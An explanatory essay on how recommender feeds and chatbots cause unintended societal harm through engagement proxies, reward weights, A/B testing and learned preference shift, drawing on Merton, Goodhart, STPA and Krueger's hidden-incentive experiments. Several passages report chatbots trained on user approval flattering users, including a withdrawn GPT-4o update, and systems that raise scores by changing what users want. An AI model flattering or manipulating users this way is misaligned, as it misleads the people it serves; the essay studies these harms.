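# Tracing unintended societal harms from recommender and generative AI systems

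## How these systems pursue narrow goals, and what counts as an unintended harm

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will react. Such systems produce the feeds on Facebook, X and TikTok, YouTube's suggestions and Netflix's rows of films. A generative system is a trained model that produces text, images or actions in response to a request; ChatGPT is the best-known example. Researchers, legislators and litigants have linked recommender systems to political polarization, low-quality information and compulsive use. Newer worries are that chatbots flatter users and that users come to rely on them emotionally.

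The usual explanation for these harms is that a company trained its system towards a narrow, measurable target and caused damage it did not intend. Laura Edelson and her co-authors, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compare this to American cars of the early 1960s. Deaths per mile rose partly because cars had grown heavier and makers had replaced some fabric with chrome. Each choice helped to sell cars, and no manufacturer wanted the deaths. Whether a particular feed or chatbot causes harm in the same way is a factual question, and answering it starts with how the target gets into the system.

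### How a feed puts posts in order

Platform companies want advertising revenue and contented users who come back, and some have civic aims as well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that none of these goals helps software choose a post for one person at one moment. Software can use engagement instead, meaning recorded user reactions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, viewing time and return visits, because almost every post on a screen yields some. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal the designers care about.

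Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, describe four stages in a typical recommender system:

1. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules.
2. Candidate generation cuts the remaining pool, sometimes billions of items, down to a manageable set by quick and rough methods.
3. Ranking gives each candidate a numerical score for this user in this context.
4. Re-ranking adjusts the order for secondary purposes, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen.

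The proxy does most of its work in the ranking stage. A model estimates the probability of each possible reaction, having learned from records of how similar users reacted to similar posts. A formula then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = Σ (weight × probability of the reaction)

The weights a feed gives to likes and comments can determine which post ranks first. In an invented example, two posts compete for the top place in a feed that counts only those two signals.

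| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with equal weights | Score with comments weighted 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Post A ranks higher when likes and comments have equal weight, but post B ranks well above it under the heavier comment weight, even though only 40 out of a thousand viewers would like post B, compared with 100 for post A. Post B moves ahead once a comment counts for more than three likes. The formula also has no term for why people comment, so a thank-you and a furious rebuttal add the same amount to a post's score.

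The ranking formula that Twitter, now X, published in 2023 weighted a reply as heavily as 27 retweets and a like half as heavily as one retweet, according to a reading by the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*. Such figures go out of date quickly. Narayanan observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that Twitter kept the weights in a separate file because it changed them often, and had already revised the file once since the release.

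Production formulas are longer. The code documentation from X (2026) lists fifteen predicted reactions. Some, including blocks, mutes and reports, have negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them is pushed down. Because people seldom report anything, a negative weight has to be large to matter. If post B also had a 0.004 chance of a report, only a weight of about −60 would cancel its lead over post A. Real probabilities are mostly lower than the invented ones. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are still useful across millions of users, although they are poor for any one person.

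Engineers choose the weights, but they do not specify which posts should get a high predicted probability. Facebook's engineers came close to doing this in 2010, when they set by hand how much a photo should count relative to text. X now reports that it has removed every hand-made feature and most rules of thumb from its system, leaving the model to infer relevance from each user's past reactions. Someone who reads the code can find the formula but cannot tell whether the feed favours angry posts, because that depends on patterns in the data.

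### How a chatbot learns what to say

A chatbot learns its behavior in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which gives it fluency and a store of facts but no consistent way of answering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of ChatGPT's training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it writes responses to prompts, and the training process rates each one and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

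The ratings come from several reward signals, scores that make some outputs more likely and others less so. They measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each score is multiplied by a weight and the results are added, much as in the feed. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan is sound. One reply points out a flaw and scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval. Another praises the plan and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of 0.2, the critical reply has the higher total, 1.00 to 0.78. If both weights are 1, the flattering reply does, 1.50 to 1.40. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

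The effects of signal weights are easier to trace in a feed than in a chatbot. A feed applies its weights each time it ranks items, so an engineer can change one weight and compare the two rankings. In a chatbot, the weights are applied during training and affect the whole model. A signal that rewarded praise for business plans may also have changed how the model talks about illness or an argument at home, and nothing in the code shows the connection.

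Recommender systems and generative AI increasingly overlap. The ranking model at X is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and X adapted it from its Grok-1 chatbot model. X released the code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, called Grok's own role in prioritising posts unclear. By X's own description, the new model still predicts likes, replies and reposts, so it uses the same proxy as the old model but predicts it better.

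The experimental system in *Bonsai* (2025) moves further away from ranking by engagement. A language model compares each post with the user's stated preferences, decides whether to include it and gives it a priority. The software then combines this ranking with others, such as recency and popularity, using weights the user sets. The feed therefore depends less on past clicks, but any biases the language model picked up in training now affect what the user sees.

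### Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

Saying that a system caused a harm implies a claim about what would have happened if the system, or one feature of it, had been different. Nobody can observe the same person in the same week with two different feeds. Companies work around this with A/B tests, which randomly assign their users to one of two versions of a product. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything else, and a later difference between them estimates the effect of the change.

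The length of such a test can change its conclusion. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that tests before a launch typically run for one or two weeks, while companies judge a team's work over six to twelve months against a holdout group of users who did not receive the new features. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen by three months, so a two-week test would have counted against the change.

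A test also gives no information about anything it does not measure. The measures for ChatGPT include thumbs-up ratings, preferences between paired answers and usage patterns. Users liked a GPT-4o update by those measures, but OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025 because it flattered them.

The choice of comparison needs the same care. The invented feed that weights comments heavily could be compared with one with equal weights, a chronological feed or no feed at all, and each comparison would measure a different effect. Cunningham and colleagues note that the supposedly chronological groups in platform experiments usually keep some quality filters and diversity rules, and that the standard feed uses much besides predicted engagement. The difference between the two therefore isn't the effect of engagement ranking alone.

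Experiments that randomise individuals are subject to interference, which a larger sample does not remove. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, reviewed 144 studies and point out that people in a control group are still affected by the choices of people in the treatment group. If a new feed makes half of a town's users angrier and they quarrel with the other half, both groups get angrier and the measured difference shrinks. Publishers who change their style to suit the new formula also change what both groups see.

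### Six steps from goal to harm

A full explanation of a harm has to connect six steps: goal, proxy, learned behaviour, exposure, effect on individuals and effect on society. The entries below are the kind of hypotheses an investigator would test.

| Step | A feed | A chatbot | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lasting use and advertising revenue | Useful answers and loyal users | Company documents, testimony |
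| Proxy | Weighted likes and comments | Reward signals that include user ratings | Published weights, internal documents |
| Learned behaviour | High scores for posts that start arguments | Agreement with the user's opinion | Training experiments, audits |
| Exposure | More arguments near the top of many feeds | Many users receive flattering answers | Audits, usage logs |
| Effect on individuals | Readers think worse of political opponents | Users hold mistaken beliefs more firmly | Randomised trials |
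| Effect on society | Parties find compromise harder | Shared standards of evidence weaken | Population data, natural experiments |

No single method traces the whole chain from a system's training to its effects on society. An audit, which systematically measures what a deployed system shows or says, may establish that angry posts rise to the top, but not that they affect readers. A randomised trial can show that a feed changes attitudes over some weeks without showing which part of the training produced that feed. A national trend that begins when a product arrives has many possible causes. Simulations let a researcher change one setting and rerun the same society, but Pappalardo and colleagues caution that they rely heavily on assumptions and are poor at revealing unexpected effects.

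The chain also feeds back into itself, because users' reactions become the next round of training data and creators learn what the formula rewards. In a 2018 note, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, and he called this a "natural pattern". Moehring and colleagues argue that the pattern is not natural, since recommender systems give creators a reason to produce such content. If Moehring and colleagues are right, what users click on at one point in time does not show what they would have wanted without the system.

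### Unforeseen, accepted and intended harm

A harm is unintended if the designers were not trying to cause it, and unanticipated if they did not foresee it. People often confuse the two, but the difference determines what an investigator should look for.

Netflix's personalised thumbnails probably had an effect that the company neither intended nor foresaw. Some users complained that the service seemed to match film thumbnails to their race, for example by showing Black viewers an image of two minor Black characters. Netflix replied that it did not ask users for their race. In the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan argues that both can be true. Viewing habits partly reflect race, he reasons, so a system that personalises by viewing history can reconstruct something like race without being designed to. Netflix's reply supports the view that the effect was unintended,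 but does not establish whether any engineer foresaw it.

A harm can be unintended even when someone foresaw and accepted it. Facebook once switched off some of its quality measures for a random group of users, which it called the "minimal integrity holdout". The largest effect came from disabling the measures against clickbait and against pages built to carry advertising. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users saw around 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active overall after two years. Facebook wanted to know what its protections achieved, and finding out evidently meant exposing these users to more junk. The harm was modest, but graver cases have the same structure, and the evidence to look for in them is a warning that reached someone with the power to act.

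Intended harm needs a different inquiry because the damage is the purpose. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) gives the example of psychological targeting of voters, as in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, where the aim was to influence an election by using people's personal data to manipulate them. A campaign may intend the manipulation while the engineers who built the targeting tools intended only to sell advertising. The same event can therefore be deliberate for one party and an accepted or unforeseen side effect for another.

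### When a harm belongs to society

Smuha, a legal scholar, treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and classifies harms by whose interest is set back. Individual harm affects an identifiable person, and collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group. Societal harm sets back an interest that people hold in common, such as equal treatment or a fair election, and it affects people who never used the system. On this view, individual harms do not become societal just because many people suffer them. Moehring and colleagues give scale more importance, but only as one of four marks of a systemic harm. The others are that it arises from feedback between the system and other parties, that it undermines important rights or institutions, and that repairing the system does not undo it.

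Suppose a feed promotes abusive replies to local councillors. The abuse harms each councillor individually, and when it affects a thousand of them it is also a collective harm. If enough councillors quit and others decide not to stand, even voters who have never used the app have fewer candidates to choose from. This is a societal harm, and improving the feed's ranking formula will not reverse it.

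A societal harm may also have no identifiable injured user. In an election with ten million voters, a feed that led one in 200 to switch from one party to the other would move 50,000 people and change the margin by 100,000, enough to decide a close contest. Nobody could identify those 50,000 people, and they would probably not feel injured. Regulation has trouble with cases like this. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), observes that European rules act mainly on illegality or clear individual harm, whereas the effects of lawful ranking and nudging can build up gradually across a population.

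An effect this small is also hard to detect in an experiment. In a trial with 10,000 voters in each group, the standard error on the difference in vote share would be about 0.7 percentage points, larger than the half-point shift that decided the imaginary election. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom move measures such as well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. One would expect a null result whether the feed had no effect or an effect of this size.

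## Theories of unintended consequences and what each tells an analyst to look for

Because experiments miss small effects and no single method covers every step from goal to harm, an investigator has to decide in advance where to look. Sociologists, economists and safety engineers have proposed several theories of how purposeful action causes unintended harm. None of them can prove that a feed or a chatbot caused harm, but each points to a different kind of evidence.

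### Merton's five sources

In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton listed five reasons why deliberate acts so often have results that nobody expected.

The simplest explanation for unintended consequences is ignorance. People act without knowing enough, sometimes because finding out would take too much time or money. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* (Liu and Dean, 2022) discusses the violent and sexual videos that once reached children on YouTube Kids. A small child may not realise that a video is disturbing and may keep watching, so viewing time gave the company little sign of trouble. Often nobody could flag the video until an adult noticed it. An analyst using this theory would look for what the company never measured.

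Error occurs when people have information but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Merton's typical case is assuming that what held in the past will continue to hold. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts with long comments, saying that this would make conversations healthier, but its own internal reports later found more toxicity and division. Liu and Dean think it plausible that long comments were only weakly correlated with hostility while Facebook was developing the measure, and that the correlation grew stronger only after launch. If so, the old data were sound, but Facebook was wrong to expect the pattern to continue. An analyst can check this by comparing the correlation between comment length and hostility before and after launch.

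Merton's third source of unintended consequences is the "imperious immediacy of interest," in which someone wants the direct result so badly that they don't consider the others. A chatbot team that needs better approval ratings by the end of the quarter may be able to test for flattery but never do it. An analyst can look for evidence of this in the numbers that staff use to justify decisions to their superiors.

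Basic values can also keep people from considering consequences, when they act because a principle requires it. In an example Merton borrowed from Max Weber, ascetic Protestants worked hard and spent little out of duty, and the wealth they built up then eroded their asceticism. A chatbot company might hold that an assistant should never judge its users, and so train a model that comforts a man who has just described bullying his wife. An analyst would look for design rules whose effects nobody has estimated.

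Finally, a prediction can change the thing it predicts. Marx forecast growing misery among workers, and Merton observed that socialist agitation helped workers to organise, which slowed the process. In a feed, a prediction usually helps to make itself true. If a model predicts that a post will attract comments, the system puts the post at the top, where more people see it and comment. Placing some posts at random would show how many comments they attract without being promoted. Formal models of preference shift describe how the same loop can change users' tastes.

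### Unanticipated is not the same as unintended

Merton's title uses the word "unanticipated". The political scientist Frank de Zwart argued in a 2015 article that later writers, including Merton himself, came to write "unintended" instead and treated the two words as synonyms. In his view, this hid the category of harms that decision-makers foresee and accept. Facebook evidently foresaw and accepted such harms with its integrity holdout.

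Whether a company foresaw a harm matters for blame. A company that did not foresee it may have been careless about finding out, while one that foresaw it and carried on made a choice. Calling the harm an "unintended consequence" makes that choice sound like bad luck. Merton's list includes causes of both kinds. Ignorance and error keep people from foreseeing a harm, whereas a pressing interest or a firm principle can lead them to go ahead even when someone in the company knows what will happen.

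What people foresee also changes over time. A harm may surprise everyone at launch and be common knowledge within the company a month later, so an investigator needs to establish when the first credible warning arrived and what changed afterwards. Foresight is harder to judge when a system learns its behaviour. Engineers may well expect that rewarding user approval will encourage some flattery without foreseeing that the model will praise a particular user's decision to stop taking medication. How much blame they deserve depends on how specific their foresight had to be, and de Zwart's distinction does not settle that.

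### How proxies fail

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. It generalises an observation about monetary policy that the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. Relationships between the money supply and other economic quantities had looked stable until the authorities tried to use them to guide policy. In 1976 the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell made a related claim about social statistics. He argued that the more decisions depend on a number, the more people will corrupt it and distort the activity behind it.

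When a feed rewards comments, Goodhart's law predicts that comment counts will become a worse guide to good conversation. Campbell's law also predicts that the conversation itself will get worse, because publishers will write to provoke comments. An analyst could test the first prediction by surveying readers before and after the feed starts rewarding comments, and the second by sampling what publishers post.

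David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in a 2018 paper on variants of Goodhart's law, separate four ways in which a proxy can fail. One needs no bad behaviour at all. Suppose a post's score S is its true value V plus a random error E, all measured as differences from the average. Choosing the highest scores then also selects the luckiest errors. If V and E are independent and follow bell curves, the expected value of a post with score s is

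s × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of E)

With equal variances, a post that scores 10 points above average is worth only 5 points more than average.

A second failure occurs at extreme values of the proxy. People who watch for thirty minutes may be happier with an app than people who watch for five, but people who watch for six hours may not be happier still. In a third, the proxy and the goal move together, but the proxy doesn't cause the goal. Contented users open an app often, but sending them more notifications makes them open it more without making them more content. The fourth occurs when other people game the proxy, as when a publisher writes a headline purely to start a quarrel.

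A proxy may also be misaligned with the goal from the start. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) examines the software that doctors and pharmacists in most US states use to score patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. The stated goal is to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the score targets drug diversion, meaning the illegal sale or misuse of prescriptions. Diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted these programmes, while overdose deaths rose. Because illicit fentanyl spread in the same period, these trends do not show that the scores caused deaths, but they do show that a fall in diversion does not guarantee fewer deaths.

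### Beer's maxim

The British management consultant Stafford Beer held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". In a 1979 book he described a car company that moved spare parts slowly from one repair shop to another. He guessed that the company saw this as a way to tie up less money in stock, but to him, as a customer waiting for his car, it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He accepted that a system's purpose depends partly on who is observing it.

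The maxim is useful when a company's stated mission conflicts with what its system does. If a feed has kept teenagers awake for five years while the company that owns it published advice on healthy sleep, an analyst has good reason to ask which internal targets reward late-night viewing.

Taken literally, though, Beer's maxim erases the difference between an aim and a side effect. City buses carry passengers and emit fumes, but a bus company would happily switch to clean buses at the same price. An analyst can apply the same test to a feed by asking whether the company would remove a harm if doing so cost it nothing. The company might gladly see users stop losing sleep if they moved their viewing to the afternoon, but it earns its money from their compulsive visits to the app. The maxim counts both harms as purposes, even though the company would resist a remedy for the compulsive visits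 much harder than one for the lost sleep.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that some technologies make serious accidents inevitable. Their parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee, which he called interactive complexity. These technologies are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Small faults then coincide, even when that looked very unlikely, and backup systems often contribute, as Jatho and colleagues note.

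Platforms only partly fit the description. A ranking change can reach hundreds of millions of people within hours and interact with publishers' tactics that no engineer knew about. But a company can reverse the change within hours, which is impossible with a reactor meltdown. For an analyst, the useful measurement is the time between the first sign of trouble and the reversal. Harms that build up over months, such as a loss of trust, leave plenty of time to react but trigger no alarm.

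Perrow's accidents still begin with failures. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson dropped that requirement in her theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a property of the whole system and accidents as the result of inadequate control over it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case in which every device worked as its makers specified. A car rental firm in Washington state used an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every parked car does on a ferry. The rental cars could not drive off at the port, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

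Leveson and Thomas also object to explaining accidents as chains of events, because a chain leaves out feedback. The same objection would apply to the six steps from goal to societal harm if an investigator left out the feedback from users and publishers.

### A short STPA of a video feed

STAMP comes with a hazard analysis method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which works backwards from the damage that people want to prevent.

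**Losses.** A loss is damage to something that stakeholders value. Two losses are enough here: viewers lose sleep (L1), and viewers in distress get worse (L2).

A **hazard** is a state of the system that leads to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. In H1, the app keeps playing videos to someone who meant to stop. In H2, a distressed viewer's feed fills with videos about despair. H1 is harmless on the first night of a holiday but harmful before an exam.

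**Control structure.** A regulator sets duties for the company, managers set targets for the ranking team, the team sets weights for the model, and the model selects videos for the viewer. Information flows in the opposite direction. The model receives viewing times, the team sees engagement totals, managers see revenue, and the regulator gets counts of removed videos.

**Unsafe control actions.** An action can be unsafe in four ways.

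| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The app offers no stopping point after two hours | H1 |
| Taking it creates the hazard | The model selects an eleventh video about despair after ten in a row | H2 |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The team checks the effect on distressed viewers only after a worldwide launch | H2 |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A bedtime reminder vanishes at one tap and does not return | H1 |

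**Missing feedback.** Viewing time looks the same whether someone enjoyed the last hour, could not stop or fell asleep with the phone on. The model therefore cannot detect H1, and neither can the managers who see only totals. The regulator's counts do not capture H2 because each video may be lawful.

A flight simulator example in Leveson and Thomas's handbook suggests a better response than telling viewers to show more willpower. The simulator's pedals kept breaking because its software left out the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel when a plane comes to a stop. Without that signal, pilots braked too hard and too long. The best remedy was to restore the signal, since stronger pedals or better training would not have addressed the cause. For the video app, that could mean letting viewers choose a stopping time and measuring how often they overrun it.

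Liu and Dean explain why the signal is hard to get. A controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, actions that have an effect, a model of the system it controls, and observations of that system. Engineers can specify all four for a self-driving car. For a recommender system, the state that matters may be a person's mood, which clicks do not reveal. They concede that "control" is an awkward word for what a feed does to people who make their own choices, and that one could equally treat the user as the controller.

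*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains that STPA does not estimate how likely any of this is. For the invented app, the method produces a list of hypotheses to test in an audit or a trial.

### What analysts found when they applied STPA

*Understanding unreflective habit formation on TikTok as a system safety problem* (Tran, 2025) reports a full STPA of TikTok in Vietnam. Tran interviewed 12 female university students and used TikTok's job advertisements to help work out who controls what. The three losses in the analysis are time, the ability to concentrate, and an identity that becomes fixed around an online persona. Tran lists 17 unsafe control actions, such as screen-time alarms that users can easily dismiss, and traces 15 of the 17 to the other two, in which the development team relies on engagement figures when choosing data and features.

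The method fitted badly in two places. Unlike an air crash, the loss of concentration does not happen in a single TikTok session, and Tran could not say at which session to count it as having occurred. Tran therefore treated each impulsive use of the app as the accident to prevent. Most of STPA's categories of cause also involve a malfunctioning part, but Tran concluded that the features were working exactly as designed. If TikTok's managers foresaw the losses, those losses belong to de Zwart's neglected category. However, Tran's evidence about what the managers knew is second-hand, and 12 interviews cannot show how common the losses are.

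Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to the opioid score and to police face recognition. The first steps of the opioid analysis revealed the mismatch between preventing overdoses and preventing diversion, which earlier researchers had needed substantial work to find. This result is less impressive because the mismatch was already in the literature. For face recognition, the team found 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions, including developers' failure to define any social or ethical measure of success. The team worked from manuals, patents and testimony without direct access to police versions of the software, which is encouraging for outside investigators. The results depend heavily on who takes part in the analysis, and the team credited its one sociologist with improving both analyses.

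Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried the method on a sepsis predictor for premature babies, an insulin-dosing algorithm and text-to-image tools. The steps still applied but had to be adapted to opaque models and complex outputs. Deciding what counts as a loss was also difficult, because people disagree about which generated images do harm, whereas everyone wants to avoid a plane crash.

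Learned behaviour changes what the control structure has to include. In the invented app, nobody wrote a rule that selects videos about despair. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) found in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* that existing practice neglects hazards from data collection and training, and they extended the control loops to cover both. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts must reinterpret the STPA steps when the controller is a trained neural network. Analysts can also treat opacity itself as a hazard, as *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) does, because it affects several groups at once.

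Sources disagree about how much effort STPA takes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts, while Leveson and Thomas say it takes far less time and money than older techniques. They also report cases in which analysts who did not know about an accident found its cause only by using STPA. Neither Tran nor Jatho and colleagues ran such a blind test, so their work shows that STPA can identify plausible hazards in learned systems, but not how many real hazards it misses.

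### Structural risk

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2019 *Lawfare* essay that people tend to sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, and that both categories draw attention to the last person or machine in the causal chain. Their third category, structural risk, covers harm that arises because a technology changes the incentives around it. They cited an interpretation that Europe's railways contributed to the outbreak of the First World War, even though they were neither misused nor faulty, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

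Publishing through a feed can work the same way. Liu and Dean quote an email from the head of BuzzFeed, who complained of "pressure to make bad content or underperform" after Facebook's 2018 change. A publisher that refused to make such content would lose readers to its rivals, and the feed would look much the same. Platforms face similar pressure from one another. Tran notes that Snapchat and Duolingo had daily "streaks" before TikTok did, and recommends that Vietnam regulate all platforms together so that harmful features do not just move to another platform.

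This changes the comparison an investigator needs, because better behavior by one company might not have prevented a harm that a binding industry-wide rule would have. The investigator also needs evidence of whether competitors copied a feature after it succeeded for one of them, and what happened to those that did not copy it. Without such evidence, "structure" can be used to explain any outcome. Blaming "structure" can also excuse everyone, which widens the responsibility gap, the difficulty of finding someone to hold responsible for what a learning system does.

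### What lists of harms leave out

Taxonomies approach the problem from the other end, by sorting the damage. The best-known, by Renee Shelby and colleagues, draws on some 170 articles and has five categories:

- representational harms, such as stereotyping or erasing a group
- allocative harms, where people unfairly lose resources or opportunities
- quality-of-service harms, where a product works worse for some people
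- interpersonal harms
- harms to society and its institutions

An analyst can use such a list to check that an STPA has not overlooked a kind of loss. The list does not help identify causes, because a single category can contain harms that arose in different ways. For example, few women may see a job advertisement because of the advertiser's choice, the price of reaching women or the ranking model's prediction of who will click.

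*Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, by Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest (2025), goes further and proposes causes. It describes "sanitization", in which a generative model puts a cheerful gloss on disturbing material. When asked to caption a photograph of used syringes in an uplifting tone where possible, GPT-4o left out the syringes and wrote about keeping communities clean and green. Without that instruction, it described the syringes accurately. A filter that reads only the caption would let the picture through, so a measure meant to make the product more pleasant weakens one meant to make it safe. This is the kind of accident Leveson describes, in which both parts do what their designers asked.

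The two captions form a small counterfactual test, which is evidence that the instruction caused the difference between them. But they are selected examples from one model, and Herlihy and colleagues do not measure how often sanitised items reach users or what happens to the people who see them.

### Hirschman's warning

All these theories can make failure seem like the normal result of any plan. The economist Albert O. Hirschman objected to this way of thinking in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found that opponents of the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state had all argued that reform would produce the opposite of its aim, an argument he called the perversity thesis. He accepted that perverse effects occur, but regarded them as an extreme case of unintended consequences, which can also be mild or even welcome.

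Facebook's 2018 change is an obvious precedent for the argument that tampering with a feed makes it worse, but other changes did not have that effect. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, for example, did no lasting damage to viewing time. A claim that a ban on automatic play would backfire therefore needs a mechanism, a comparison and an estimate of size, just as a claim that automatic play does harm would. The size matters because a ban can be partly offset and still help. For example, if viewers responded by tapping "next" and lost a fifth of the sleep the ban had saved them, four-fifths of the benefit would remain.

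## Formal models and training experiments: when a system gains by changing its users

A system that learns from users' reactions can raise its score by getting better at giving people what they want, or by changing people so that they react more often or more predictably. The second method works through a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that results from what the system showed or said. This shift can happen without anyone planning it. Researchers have studied it mostly with equations and simulated users, whose preferences they can read directly.

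### A two-period example

A hypothetical feed shows a user one item today and one tomorrow. Calm content has a 0.5 chance of a click each time. Provocative content has a 0.4 chance at first, but one viewing gets the user used to it and raises the chance to 0.8.

| Today | Tomorrow | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Calm | Provocative | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Provocative | Calm | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
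| Provocative | Provocative | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

A system that counts only the next click shows calm content, which yields 0.5 expected clicks today, against 0.4 for provocative content. It does the same tomorrow, for a total of 1.0. A system that counts both days shows provocative content twice, for a total of 1.2. This loses 0.1 expected clicks today but makes the user click more tomorrow. Provocative content gives the higher weighted total whenever tomorrow's click counts for more than a third of today's.

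Counting only the next click does not fully protect users. Suppose the short-sighted system sometimes shows a random item to gather data. A user who happens to get provocative content today has a 0.8 chance of clicking on more of it tomorrow, so the system will supply it from then on, even though it had no incentive to create the taste.

This arithmetic does not show that the user is worse off. The same numbers could fit someone who finds jazz difficult at first and then comes to love it. Calling the change a harm requires a separate judgement about what is good for the user.

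### Incentives that short-sighted training hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A feed can cause such a shift by changing who uses it, as when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, or by changing what a given reader wants. Some shifts are welcome. For example, people buy collision-warning devices because the warnings help drivers avoid the collisions the devices predict.

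Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a behaviour would raise a system's score but its learning method does not produce that behaviour more often than chance. In the two-period example, the incentive to provoke exists for both systems but is hidden for the one that counts only the next click.

To find out when such incentives stay hidden, the researchers had a learning program play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round but reduced the next round's score by a full point. The researchers set the program to maximize only its current score, so it should have defected every time. Cooperation was the warning sign, because it meant the program was giving up reward now for a higher score later.

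Ordinary learning methods almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners. Their main version, population-based training, runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts every learner's settings. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. No learner took the future into account, but those that happened to cooperate had better scores at selection time, so the outer loop copied them.

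Removing the outer loop does not always solve the problem. Without one, Q-learning, a standard method, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A program that cooperates now has usually cooperated on the previous move too, so it tends to be in the better situation, and Q-learning mistakenly attributes that advantage to the current move.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that readers grow more interested in whatever topic tops the page, and that readers who dislike the top article visit less often. Every ten steps, an outer loop chose among 20 recommenders according to how accurately they predicted clicks. Accuracy rose faster with the outer loop, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those from the outer loop caused more change when accuracy exceeded 60% and less change below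 that level. The researchers built the shift itself into the simulation, so the results show only that selection can speed it up or enlarge it.

Their proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through different copies of the environment, so that each learner faces the consequences of another's actions. It removed most of the cooperation in the game but did not work well on the simulated news site.

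### Is repeated A/B testing an outer loop?

A company that tests two versions of a product and keeps the one with more engagement is also selecting among learning algorithms. This favours versions that change users only if each user stays with one version long enough for the change in taste to increase engagement. In the two-period example, the calm feed would win a one-day test and the provocative feed would win a two-day test. So the longer tests that catch slow effects also count engagement from tastes a version has created in that version's favour.

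Reassigning users before each new test offers some protection because it spreads the tastes that an earlier version created evenly across both groups, much as in context swapping, so they favour neither group. Those tastes can still affect which version does better across all users, and reassignment does not prevent changes that happen during the test.

A/B testing probably selects less strongly than population-based training. Krueger and colleagues found more cooperation with larger populations and more frequent selection, whereas a company compares a few versions over days or weeks. Its staff can also reject a winning version that looks harmful. However, the company can keep selecting versions for years.

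*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of such a process at Meta. It describes the development of the chatbot characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, Meta collects conversations, trains reward models to estimate which replies are engaging, updates the chatbot and tests the new version on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

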